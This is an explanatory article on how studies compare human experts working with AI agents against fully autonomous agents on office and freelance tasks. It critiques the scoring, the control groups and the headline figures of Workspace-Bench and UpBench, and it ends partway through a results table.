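# Human Experts Working with AI Agents Compared with Fully Autonomous Agents on Professional Office Work

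## Ways of dividing work between an expert and an agent, and how results are scored

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, code and a web browser. A company can give an agent a piece of office work, such as a budget or a market analysis, and accept whatever the agent delivers, or it can have a qualified person take part before the result is final, an arrangement called "expert-in-the-loop". Researchers have tried to measure how the expert's involvement affects the quality, speed and cost of the work. Their findings differ a good deal, partly because they involve the expert at different points in the work and partly because they score the results differently.

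### One quarterly report, four arrangements

A finance manager, for example, might need a quarterly report. The sales figures are in three spreadsheets, one of which is an out-of-date copy. The reason for a bad month is somewhere in an email thread. The company also changed how it counts returns in the middle of the quarter, and the only record of the change is a memo.

Under **autonomous execution**, the manager writes the request and the agent does everything else. It searches the folders, picks the spreadsheets, calculates the totals, drafts the text and delivers a file. If it picks an out-of-date copy of a spreadsheet, the error carries into every later figure, and the manager finds out only after delivery, if at all.

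Under **assisted execution**, the manager produces the report and uses the agent as a tool. The manager chooses the files, asks the agent to merge two tables or draft a paragraph, and decides what to keep. How far this differs from autonomous execution depends on the person. In a study that Fortune (2026) described, all participants had the same tools and task, and none were given different instructions on how to work with the AI. Some still passed the sub-tasks to the AI and accepted its outputs with small edits or none. Their work was fast and polished but lacked depth. Accepting the agent's choice where the expert could have made another is called deference. When an expert defers at every step, assisted execution is close to autonomous execution, but with the added cost of the expert's salary.

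**Review and retry** starts with a complete report from the agent. The manager reads it and comments (for example, that the March total comes from the old file, or that returns should be net), and the agent produces a new version. The manager spends time reading the report instead of building it. The weak point is that a tidy table doesn't show when its numbers come from the wrong file, so the manager has to check the sources.

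In a **supervised takeover**, the manager watches the agent work and steps in when needed. If the agent opens the old spreadsheet, the manager stops it and either points it to the right one and lets it continue, or does the difficult part by hand. This catches the error before it affects later steps, but the manager has to keep watching for as long as the agent runs.

Real workflows are messier than this. The marketing newsletter chiefmartec adds people "before the loop", who write the rules and examples an agent follows, and people "at the edge", who see only the exceptions. It also points out that an intern who spends 15 seconds ticking a box and a specialist with 20 years' experience who spends 45 minutes on a hard decision both count as a human in the loop. A result for "human plus AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the human was, at what stage they were involved and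 how long they spent.

### Agent, model and harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To open a spreadsheet, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools, and the model replies with an action, such as "open this file". The harness carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the work is finished or the harness stops it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Anthropic also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

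This matters for any comparison with experts, because the same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, includes ten models that ran in the same five harnesses, in two configurations each. For a given model and configuration, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 8.6 percentage points. The gap can be far larger on a single task. On one hard task in *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the same model met 9, 12, 21 and 0 of 25 criteria in four harnesses.

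Some of that variation has little to do with how good the harness is. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% on a benchmark with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. Its remedy for ordinary noise is to rerun the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, then compare the differences between harnesses with the differences between reruns. Harness choice also mattered less than model choice in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. The spread between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the spread between the best and worst harness.

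Still, 8.6 points is as large as many of the gains attributed to human involvement. If the experts in a study use a polished commercial agent while the "agent alone" runs in a basic harness, the software may account for some of the gap between them.

### Scoring the work

A quarterly report has no single right answer, so graders use a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. "Revenue for March equals $4.2 million" is a better criterion than "Is the calculation correct?", which two graders may answer differently. The grader should also check the finished file and ignore the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

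Suppose an agent attempts three tasks with 20 criteria each, and meets 18, 12 and 6 of them. The *rubric pass rate* is the share of all criteria that it met:

(18 + 12 + 6) / 60 = 36 / 60 = 60%.

The *completion rate* is the share of tasks that reach a required standard, and it depends heavily on how high that standard is. The agent met 90%, 60% and 30% of the criteria on the three tasks.

| Share of criteria a task must meet | Tasks that qualify | Completion rate |
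|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 80% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 of 3 | 0% |

So the same three pieces of work can correctly be scored as 67%, 60%, 33% or 0%, depending on the scoring rule. Published definitions vary in the same way. Tang and colleagues report completion at thresholds such as 80% of a task's criteria. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of freelance jobs, counts a job as complete only if it passes every criterion that an expert labelled critical or important.

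Overall scores can also mislead when rubrics differ in length, because pooling criteria and averaging tasks can give different results. If an agent meets 18 of 20 criteria on one task and 1 of 5 on another, pooling the criteria gives 19 of 25, or 76%, while averaging the two task scores gives 55%.

Neither measure is always better. The rubric pass rate gives credit for partly finished work, which is useful if an expert is going to finish it. But it usually weights all criteria equally, so a report that meets 18 of 20 scores 90%, even though it is worthless if one of the two it misses is the revenue total. Both measures also leave out whatever the rubric omits. Upwork, the freelance marketplace behind UpBench, says its completion measure doesn't cover subjective details like tone and style, so a "complete" project may fall short of what a professional would deliver. If experts mainly improve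 tone and judgement, such a rubric will understate their contribution.

The same gain in completion rate can look very different when reported in percentage points than when reported relative to the starting rate. Upwork (2025) announced a boost of "up to 70%" from human and agent collaboration. The largest relative gain in UpBench was a rise from 19.6% to 33.5%, which is about 14 percentage points, or about 70% relative to the starting rate. Had the agent started at 40%, the same 14 points would have been a 35% improvement, so relative figures make the expert's help look larger when the agent is weaker. Readers who see only the 70% could think that most of the jobs now succeed, when about two thirds of them still fail.

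### Isolating what the expert adds

Isolating the expert's contribution requires comparing four groups on the same tasks. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the groups relate to each other.

| Group | Rubric pass rate | Expert's time | Agent's running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 70% | 8 hours | none |
| Agent alone | 50% | none | $4 |
| Agent retrying without feedback | 58% | none | $8 |
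| Expert with agent | 76% | 1 hour | $8 |

The team beats the lone agent by 26 points. Eight of those points come from a second attempt, which needs no expert, so the expert contributes the other 18. The team scores only 6 points higher than the expert working alone, but it saves seven hours. An employer would probably care most about the comparison with the expert alone, while a developer who wants to know how far an agent is from working unsupervised would care about the expert's 18 points.

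Without a score for the **expert alone**, nobody can tell whether the agent helped. The team's 76% might be lower than what the same expert would have scored without the agent, as happens when people defer to a bad draft. Workspace-Bench lacks this comparison because its experts could use agents and it reports no results for experts working without them.

Without an **agent alone** condition, a study can't show whether people add anything to the agent's work. For example, a company that gives an AI assistant to half of its staff can learn whether the assistant helps them, but not whether they still improve on what the assistant would produce by itself.

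Researchers most easily forget to include a **retry without feedback** group, though retrying alone can account for a surprising share of the improvement. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing any job on each attempt, purely by luck. If it retries the 80% that failed, it completes a fifth of those as well, for a total of 36%. That is more than the 34% in the earlier example, without any advice. In practice, an agent that fails a job once will often fail it again, so the true effect of a second chance should be smaller. Researchers need this group to measure how much smaller. Somebody also has to know which jobs failed, and that verdict is itself a kind of expert help. The cleanest control tells the agent that its first attempt failed but not why.

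A study that doesn't test an expert working with an agent can only compare how well each works alone. If each meets 60% of the criteria, together they might meet nearly all of them, or they might both miss the same ones, and their separate scores aren't enough to tell which.

Studies should report the time and cost of each group's work, because the groups seldom get equal amounts of either. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PaperBench, a test of replicating machine-learning papers, where human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times the time budget. Graders should not know which group produced which file, or their opinion of AI will affect the scores. The expert who gives the agent feedback should not see the rubric, because they would then be passing on the grading criteria.

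Even with well-chosen comparison groups, the choice of tasks can determine the result. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 experienced programmers and found pass rates of 18.89% for people alone, 0.67% for AI alone and 31.11% for the two together. But the benchmark accepted a task template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its instances and each of several stronger models at most 10%, so a low score for AI alone was built into the selection. The benchmark also included tedious components meant to make purely manual work inefficient, which lowers the score for people alone. The experiment shows that a team can beat both of its members on some tasks, but not how common such tasks are in real jobs.

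### Should benchmarks include people at all?

Most AI benchmarks have no human participant, so they provide results only for agents working alone. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that researchers should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks jointly. They argue that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that test how well a model does a human's task by itself will lead developers to build replacements for people instead of aids to them. They add that some qualities, such as whether a user can follow the system's explanations, are hard to observe without a user, and that joint tasks can be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

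The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, turns this into a design. An evaluator specifies who the human is, what the human and the model can each see and do, and how to score the outcome. Performance is then a function of two inputs,

Y = f(K, L),

where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The expert alone is f(0, L), the agent alone is f(K, 0) and the team is f(K, L). A retry without feedback fits in as well, as a larger K with L still at zero. The most useful quantity is probably ∂f/∂L, the improvement from one more minute of the expert's time. In the invented example, suppose the first ten minutes of comments lift the score from 58% to 72% and the other fifty lift it to 76%. The early minutes are worth 1.4 points each and the later ones 0.08, and a manager who knew this would stop after ten.

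Some evidence suggests that a model's score when working alone is a poor guide to its usefulness as an assistant. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), models either completed seven work tasks directly or wrote guidance for a weaker language model that then did the task. The best model at doing the work lost its lead at assisting on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any model. A panel of language models judged the results. A human expert can ignore bad advice and may be slower to take good advice, so the findings support testing teams but don't predict how teams that include people would perform.

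Standalone tests are still needed. They are fast and cheap, and a laboratory can repeat them on every new model, whereas a study with people needs recruitment, payment and often ethics approval. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) shares much of Haupt and Brynjolfsson's view but accepts the need for standalone tests. It proposes three tiers: standalone tests for basic screening, simulated users for quick design work, and real participants for systems close to deployment. The second tier is the least reliable because simulated users probably understate the biases and fatigue of real ones, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge.

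Standalone tests are also useful because some agents will work unsupervised, whatever their designers recommend, and users need to know how often those agents fail. The incentive argument is about what developers ought to build, so it would hold even if experts were found to add nothing to today's agents. Finding out whether experts add anything requires both the agent's score alone and its score with an expert. A LessWrong post, *Cyborg evals*, suggests tracking both scores across model generations. When a model alone can do everything that the same model and a person can do together, the person no longer adds to the result.

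## An office benchmark with an expert-plus-agent group: Workspace-Bench

Workspace-Bench, released by Tang and colleagues in May 2026, compares agents working alone with experts working with agents on the same 100 office tasks. Experts with agents met 80.7% of the criteria, and the best agent alone met about 61%. Tang and colleagues conclude that human intervention "remains an indispensable component" of high-quality work on complex tasks. The gap is large, but they omit most of the information needed to identify its cause, and newer models appear to have closed part of it.

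### Simulated workers and their files

Each task takes place in the folders of one of five simulated workers at an internet company: a researcher, a backend developer, an operations manager, a logistics manager and a product manager. Together they have 20,476 files in 74 formats, stored in 3,299 folders that go up to eight levels deep. The researcher has the most files (11,020) and the product manager the fewest (1,379).

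Tang and colleagues wrote a profile for each role and had agents generate a matching folder tree, with some deliberately redundant folders and ambiguous names. A crawler then filled the folders with public papers, reports, spreadsheets and code. Language models wrote the material that connects such files in a real office, like an email about a paper or a meeting note about a design document. Domain experts checked that the result was plausible. Some files exist in several versions, so an agent that opens "report_v1" has to work out whether "report_final" replaces it.

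The tasks are more closely based on real jobs. Participants in an internal questionnaire described their own work, experts condensed the answers into 154 scenarios, and 25 annotators turned these into 388 tasks. For each task, an annotator wrote the request, listed the necessary files, produced a reference answer and wrote the grading criteria, which took more than three hours on average. The requests are deliberately vague, so the agent has to work out which files in the folders matter.

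Workspace-Bench has 7,399 criteria, or about 19 per task. Roughly 55% of them check the finished output, 25% check basics such as the file's name, format and location, and 20% check the process, such as whether the agent reasoned soundly.

The annotators also drew a file dependency graph for each task. The files that an agent must use are the points of the graph, and a link between two points marks a relationship, such as a summary that someone derived from a particular spreadsheet. An average task has 4.7 files and 5.1 links. An AI judge reconstructs the agent's own graph from the log of its actions and compares the two with an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of what the agent used was right) and recall (how much of what it needed it found). Suppose a task needs nine files and the agent uses eight, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/9 = 0.67, and

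F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.67 / (0.75 + 0.67) ≈ 0.71.

The score for links is calculated the same way. Agents scored far higher on files than on links, which suggests that they can find the relevant documents but often don't understand how one relates to another. A few agents scored well on both and still delivered poor work.

The published agent results and the expert result all come from a 100-task subset called Lite, which keeps the same mix of roles and difficulty and costs about 70% less to run. Testing 28 agents on it produces roughly 53,000 verdicts. Tang and colleagues used Seed-2.0-Lite, a language model from ByteDance, where several of them work, to make these judgments. The judge is given the delivered files, the input files, the criteria and the agent's log. It must fail any criterion for which it can't find evidence, but it is allowed to ignore small differences in file names or rounding.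 The main text of the paper gives no figure for how often this judge agrees with human graders.

### A strategy from nine files

One of the operations manager's tasks is to produce a global product strategy. The agent has to draw on regional business data, product catalogues, logistics records and customer segmentation files, then compare the markets, diagnose problems and recommend actions. It first has to find the nine relevant files, and it has to read them together. For example, a region that sells well but receives its deliveries late might need a new warehouse, but an agent that read only the sales data would recommend more advertising.

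Of the 25 criteria, 21 concern the strategy itself, 2 concern the basics and 2 concern the process. The table shows how many criteria each combination of model and harness met. Codex is OpenAI's harness, DeepAgent is LangChain's, and Hermes and OpenClaw are open-source projects.

| Model | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | DeepAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 4 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
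| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 12 |
| Grok-4.3 | 20 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 11 | 0 | 9 | 12 |

The average is 13.6 criteria, or 55%. Three combinations reached 22 and none reached 25. MiniMax-M2.7 produced one of the three best strategies when run in Hermes but scored zero in OpenClaw. Even a weak strategy should satisfy a few criteria, so the agent may never have delivered a usable file in OpenClaw.

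Although this was one of the hard tasks, eight of the 28 combinations met at least 80% of its criteria. Those eight drafts would give a manager a decent start. The manager might do better to start over than to use one of the other 20, but would have to read the draft to know.

### The experts' lead

Tang and colleagues recruited 20 domain experts to do the Lite tasks. The experts received only the request and the worker's files, and they could use agents as tools. They met 80.7% of the criteria, about 20 percentage points more than the best of the 28 autonomous setups (GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent, 61.0%) and about 37 more than the average (43.3%). The worst setup met 13.8%.

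The agents look much worse by completion rate. No setup met every criterion on more than 16 of the 100 tasks, and the average was fewer than 11.

| Setup | Rubric pass rate | Tasks with at least 70% of criteria met | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent | 61.0% | 45% | 29% | 16% |
| GLM-5.1 in OpenClaw | 57.5% | 46% | 23% | 14% |
| Kimi-2.5 in Hermes | 49.1% | 31% | 20% | 16% |
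| MiniMax-M2.7 in Codex | 42.7% | 31% | 18% | 16% |
| Grok-4.3 in DeepAgent | 13.8% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

Three setups tie at 16%, even though their rubric pass rates range from 42.7% to 61.0%. GLM-5.1's 18-point lead over MiniMax-M2.7 in rubric pass rate came entirely from work that was still unfinished at the end. For a company that wants to send out reports without checking them, neither is better than the other.

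Near misses can be useful to a company with an expert who can fix them. GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent completed 16 tasks and came within 10% of completing another 13. Tasks have 19 criteria on average, so a near miss usually lacks one criterion, or two if the list is longer. An expert who could spot the problem in each of those 13 reports might nearly double the number of finished tasks with little work, but the expert wouldn't know which 13 reports to fix.

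More computation didn't reliably produce better work. GLM-5.1 needed fewer than 30 turns per task in Hermes (a turn is one round of the harness's loop) and almost 60 in DeepAgent, where it scored only about three points higher. Weaker models often used 40 to 60 turns and scored between 30% and 45%, because they repeated failed steps or continued further down a wrong path.

### What the agents got wrong

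Tang and colleagues sorted the failed criteria into five types. Most failed because of missing content or reasoning errors, such as wrong totals, faulty sorting or a false connection between two facts. Format and process errors were rare. A typical failure is therefore a report that looks right and is in the requested format, but lacks a section or contains a wrong number.

The agents struggled most with tasks that mix file formats or depend on tracing versions. In DeepAgent, GLM-5.1 met at least 70% of the criteria on nearly half of the tasks that involve exploring folders, but on only about 30% of those that mix formats, such as linking a chart on a slide to the spreadsheet behind it. Agents also did better in the folders of the backend developer and the researcher, where much of the work is code or structured data, than in those of the product and operations managers.

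In a real office, a little human help should go furthest on version problems, because whoever saved the files often knows which copy is current and can tell the agent in seconds. The experts in this study weren't supposed to have that advantage, because the folders belonged to an invented worker. The experts missed 19% of the criteria, but Tang and colleagues don't break down these errors by type, so readers can't tell whether the experts avoided the agents' typical mistakes or just made fewer of them.

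### Are the experts indispensable?

Workspace-Bench has only two of the four groups in the ideal comparison. It doesn't include a group of experts working alone, so the experts who reached 80.7% with agents might have done as well without them. The agents may have saved them some work without raising their score.

Tang and colleagues don't say which agents the experts used. If the experts had access to a stronger model than the 28 setups did, part of their lead is due to the model. The paper also doesn't report how long the experts took. A result of 80.7% is a good reason to keep a manager involved if it takes ten minutes of the manager's time, but it might not be if it takes a full day. The only hint is that annotators needed three hours or more per task, which included writing the criteria as well as solving the task.

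The experts' completion rate is also missing, and a rubric pass rate of 80.7% could mean they completed anything from none of the tasks to about four in five. So the best agents' 16% completion rate can't be compared with the experts', although completion rate is the measure that matters most for unsupervised work.

In *Object-Oriented Harness*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents can gain without human help. Their study comes close to providing the missing control group, though with a much weaker agent. They ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same 100 Lite tasks, repeated the whole test three times, and compared several ways of using more computing power.

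| Method | Rubric pass rate | Completion rate (all criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| One attempt, then the agent revises it | 27.9% | 3.3% |
| Best of two attempts | 32.5% | 5.7% |
| Best of five attempts | 37.7% | 7.7% |
| Specialised harnesses | 39.5% | 8.3% |

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, picked the best attempt without seeing any grades. For the last row, Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote specialised harnesses, using the 288 tasks outside Lite for practice, and another model chose one for each new task. Asking the agent to revise its own work barely helped. Using five attempts and a good selector added 12 points, and better harnesses added 14.

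Subtracting those 12 points from the experts' 20 would be wrong, because an agent that starts at 25% has more easy failures to fix than one that starts at 61%. Some of the gain also comes from the stronger model's judgement. But Tang and colleagues compared their experts with agents that had a single run each, and a company deciding whether it needs an expert could also pay for five runs and a selector.

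The paper's showcase tasks support the same conclusion. Workspace-Bench lists every setup's score on five hard tasks, one per role, with 104 criteria in total. The best results on each task were 21 of 25, 14 of 14, 21 of 21, 16 of 19 and 22 of 25, for a total of 94 of 104, or 90%. This comparison is unfair because it picks the best results after seeing the grades, and five tasks are very few. Still, at least one agent did most of what the annotators wanted on each task. A large part of the problem was that no single agent did so consistently, and adding an expert isn't the only possible way to fix that.

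Li and colleagues also report that their basic agent's rubric pass rate had a standard deviation of 3 points over the three runs, which gives some idea of the noise. If the setups in the earlier study varied as much, a difference of three or four points between two of them means little, but noise that small can't explain a lead of 20 points.

### Did the experts know the tasks?

Familiarity with the tasks might explain some of it. In their acknowledgments, Tang and colleagues thank one "data annotation team" both for constructing the 388 tasks and for "conducting the human baseline testing". They name 25 people, as many as the annotators who wrote the tasks, and four of the names are also in the author list. "Conducting" might only mean that the team organised the test for other people, and Tang and colleagues write in the main text that the project "recruited" the experts. But if the annotators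 were the experts, some may have worked on tasks for which they had written the reference answer and the criteria. Tang and colleagues don't mention any rule against this.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With 25 annotators and five roles, there are about five annotators per role. Suppose that the experts came from this team and each received random tasks from their own role, so that a fifth of the tasks were their own, and suppose that they met 95% of the criteria on those. Their score on the other tasks would then be

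(80.7 − 0.2 × 95) / 0.8 ≈ 77%,

which is still 16 points above the best agent. In this case, authorship makes little difference.

People other than the author had also seen the tasks, because human experts cross-checked every request, graph, reference answer and set of criteria before release. If the group already knew half of the tasks, and again met 95% of the criteria on those, the same calculation gives 66% on the rest, and the lead shrinks to about 5 points. The 95% and the two shares are guesses, but they show that familiarity could account for anything from a small part of the lead to most of it. Knowing who did which tasks would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report this.

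Annotators would also have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, because they know the folders and the kinds of things the criteria cover. A quarter of the criteria concern names, formats and locations, which anyone who has written a few dozen rubrics would get right by habit.

Tang and colleagues don't explain how the judge graded the experts on the process criteria, which make up a fifth of the total. The judge can consult an agent's action log, but a person doesn't leave a comparable one. If the judge readily passed the experts on all of these criteria, their score would rise considerably, but if it strictly applied the rule about missing evidence, their score would fall.

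So "indispensable" is too strong. Experts working with agents produced better work than the agents of spring 2026 did in one unsupervised attempt, and the lead is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, unless the experts already knew many of the tasks. But people are indispensable only if no arrangement without them does as well, and Tang and colleagues tested just the simplest such arrangement.

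### Steady scores on harder tasks

Tang and colleagues also base their case for the human contribution on task difficulty. Averaged over the 28 setups, the agents' rubric pass rate falls from 51.4% on easy tasks to 46.0% on medium and 35.7% on hard ones, while the experts' rate does not decline significantly. They attribute this to the experts' "inherent ability" to see how files relate, and more generally to people's cognitive and planning abilities. On the project's web page, they add that the gap between people and agents grows with the number of hidden dependencies between files.

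Several agents don't follow that pattern, however.

| Setup | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent | 59.2% | 61.9% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus in Hermes | 51.8% | 50.4% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 42.9% | 51.5% | 43.4% |
| GLM-5.1 in Hermes | 73.9% | 57.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro in Hermes | 42.4% | 30.7% | 15.2% |

GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent and Qwen-3.6-Plus in Hermes both score about as well on hard tasks as on easy ones, without human help. In Hermes, GLM-5.1's score drops by almost 22 points from easy to hard tasks, so whether a score holds up can depend on the harness alone. Only about 14 of the 100 Lite tasks are easy, so one or two lucky results can also shift the easy-task scores in the first column.

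The experts' scores may also stay level because the difficulty scale measures what is hard for software. Annotators labelled a task hard if it involved mixed formats or version tracing, the two skills that agents lack most. A person may not find it harder to work with a slide deck and a spreadsheet than with two spreadsheets. A scale based on what tires or confuses people, such as reconciling 4,000 rows by hand, might show the experts' scores falling and the agents' scores holding steady.

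The argument still has some merit. A steady 80% is more impressive than a steady 60%, and most agents do get worse as tasks get harder. If the experts' score is sound, their lead over the average agent must be widest on the hard tasks, so a manager with limited time should look at those first. But the experts could use agents, so we can't tell from their results whether the steadiness came from the humans.

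### Three sets of results in one paper

Readers who look up Workspace-Bench may find other figures for the agents, because Tang and colleagues have revised the paper and it still contains results from different rounds of testing.

| Round | Agents tested | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three harnesses, five models | 15 | nearly 60%, GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent | 45.1% |
| Four harnesses including Claude Code, seven models including Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 68.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw | 47.4% |
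| Four harnesses including Codex, seven models, none from Anthropic | 28 | 61.0%, GLM-5.1 in DeepAgent | 43.3% |

The expert figure is 80.7% throughout. The paper's abstract gives the 68.7% and the 47.4%, while the detailed results table, the only place where a reader can check the averages, matches the last row. The choice of agent figure changes the experts' lead from 12 points against 68.7% to almost 20 against 61.0%. Tang and colleagues don't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 is missing from the detailed table.

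ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1*, an undated page about the company's own models, gives some reason to distrust the higher figure. It reports a score of 55.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the benchmark, almost 14 points lower. It also reports 32.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, near the middle of the 27.1% to 37.2% range that the model scored in the paper's four harnesses, so ByteDance's testing doesn't seem unusually harsh overall. A change in the harness, the criteria or the judge could produce a 14-point difference for a single model.

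### Scores since May

The highest later scores from a first-hand source come from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, which published them with its Qwen3.8 model in August 2026. ByteDance's figures are listed below them for comparison.

| Model | Score | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.7% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.7% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.8% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | Qwen |
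| Qwen3.7-Max | 61.4% | Qwen |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7% | ByteDance Seed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.1% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.1 Turbo | 54.7% | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 53.0% | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.8% | ByteDance Seed |

If these scores and those in the paper's detailed table are on the same scale, the experts' lead over the best agent shrank from about 20 points to 12 within a few months. It is far from certain that they are. Qwen describes the harness or settings for many of the other benchmarks in its table, but for this one it doesn't specify the harness, the judge or whether the models did the Lite tasks or all 388. No model appears in both Qwen's list and the paper, so the scales can't be checked by comparing a shared model's scores. Claude Fable 5's score also happens to match the 68.7% that one abstract gives for Claude Opus 4.7, so a reader who starts from that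 abstract would conclude that the gap hasn't narrowed.

The narrowing is probably real. Qwen3.8-Max scores 6 points higher than its predecessor in what is presumably the same setup, and across the two lists, later versions of Claude and GPT score higher than earlier ones. But neither company reports a completion rate, so these scores don't show whether the newer models finish many more tasks or, like GLM-5.1 in May, mostly get further into tasks they don't finish.

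Neither list has a score for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026. Outside groups can't add these scores to the official leaderboard yet, because Workspace-Bench limits it to results from the paper or its repository.

The experts' score also needs updating, because it dates from May and the experts reached it with whatever agents they had then. Comparing it with an August model's score makes the experts' contribution look smaller than it would if they had the new agent too. With Claude Fable 5, the same 20 people might score higher than 80.7%, or they might accept more of its mistakes because its reports look more convincing.

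## Expert feedback after a failed attempt: Upwork's freelance jobs

UpBench, which Upwork built from jobs on its own marketplace, tracks what happens to individual failed jobs after an expert comments on them. Workspace-Bench couldn't show this because its experts and agents produced separate pieces of work. Yi and colleagues had three agents attempt 322 UpBench jobs, had experts comment on failed attempts, and let the agents try again. After one round of comments, each agent had completed between 37 and 45 more jobs. Nobody knows how many of those were completed because of the comments, since no agent got a second attempt without them.

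### Small jobs and basic agents

Clients had posted and paid for all 322 jobs, and freelancers had already completed them. Upwork chose only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone and a clear scope, and 90% had budgets between $10 and $200. In *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost in Work* (2025), Rabinovich, the company's chief technology officer, says such simple jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on the platform. Upwork left out open-ended and complex work because it expected agents to fail at it.

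For each job, a freelancer wrote between 5 and 20 pass-or-fail criteria and labelled them by importance. These freelancers had excellent records on Upwork, but the paper's acknowledgements thank only eight, whom Upwork divided into a technical group and a general one. The general group covered accounting, admin, marketing, translation and writing, so the person who checked a translation may not have been a translator.

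The agents were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all in the same minimal harness. They could read text attachments and save files, but they had no web access, so they couldn't do some of the jobs even with an expert's comments. Of the five sample jobs on Upwork's index page, one is to make a spreadsheet of every bank listed on a certain website, and another is to find marketing contacts at American app companies. The most common attachments included JPG and PNG images, which a tool for reading text may not have been able to open.

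### From the first attempt to the second

The agent receives the job post and attachments, splits the job into sub-goals, writes a short plan and produces a deliverable. A freelancer then marks each criterion as passed or failed and explains the verdict in writing. If every critical and important criterion passes, the job is complete.

If the attempt fails, the agent gets the job again, along with its earlier submission and the freelancer's comments, and produces a new version. A freelancer grades the new version against the same criteria. The procedure allows more rounds, but only Claude went through a second round of feedback.

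Experts took about 20 minutes on average for each review, according to the news site VentureBeat. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, a critique written for managers, gives 14.5 minutes for runs with human guidance and 3.6 minutes for runs without it. The 20-minute and 14.5-minute figures conflict unless the latter leaves out some of the expert's time, or one is a median and the other a mean.

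### One gain, three percentages

Yi and colleagues publish percentages, but these are precise enough to work out the number of jobs behind them.

| Agent | Completed alone | Completed after feedback | Failed jobs retried | Rescued | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 128 (39.8%) | 165 (51.2%) | 159 of 194 | 37 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 (19.9%) | 104 (32.3%) | 222 of 258 | 40 | 18.0% |
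| GPT-5 | 63 (19.6%) | 108 (33.5%) | 237 of 259 | 45 | 19.0% |

The rescue rate is the share of retried jobs that pass on the second attempt. It leaves out failed jobs that nobody retried, and Claude had 35 of those. If feedback had rescued them at the same rate, Claude would have completed about eight more jobs, raising its completion rate to 54%. The published totals therefore slightly understate what one round of feedback could do.

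GPT-5's 45 rescued jobs can produce three quite different percentages:

- 45 / 322 = 14%, the gain in completion rate in percentage points
- 45 / 237 = 19%, the rescue rate
- 45 / 63 = 71%, the gain relative to what GPT-5 completed alone

Upwork's headline figure of "up to 70%" is a relative gain. Claude had the highest rescue rate and the best final result, but its 37 rescued jobs were a relative gain of only 29%. VentureBeat wrote in a heading that feedback boosts "AI completion rates up to 70%", but the best agent completed only 51% of the jobs.

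Claude alone also did better than either of the other agents did with an expert's help. Someone who used GPT-5 in 2025 would have gained 14 points by adding an expert, or 20 by switching to Claude without one.

At 20 minutes per review, commenting on GPT-5's 237 retried failures would take 79 hours, or about an hour and three quarters for each job that succeeded on the retry. That doesn't include reviewing the second attempts or the first attempts that succeeded. Yi and colleagues also give a formula for how valuable a job must be to justify using an expert.

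### Four data-science jobs

The press quoted the 70% figure most, followed by Claude's rise from 64% to 93% in data science. The benchmark has only 14 data-science jobs, each worth about 7 percentage points, so Claude went from 9 completed jobs to 13. On the same jobs, feedback added one completed job for GPT-5 and none for Gemini.

| Category | Jobs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
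| Web, mobile and software | 19 | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
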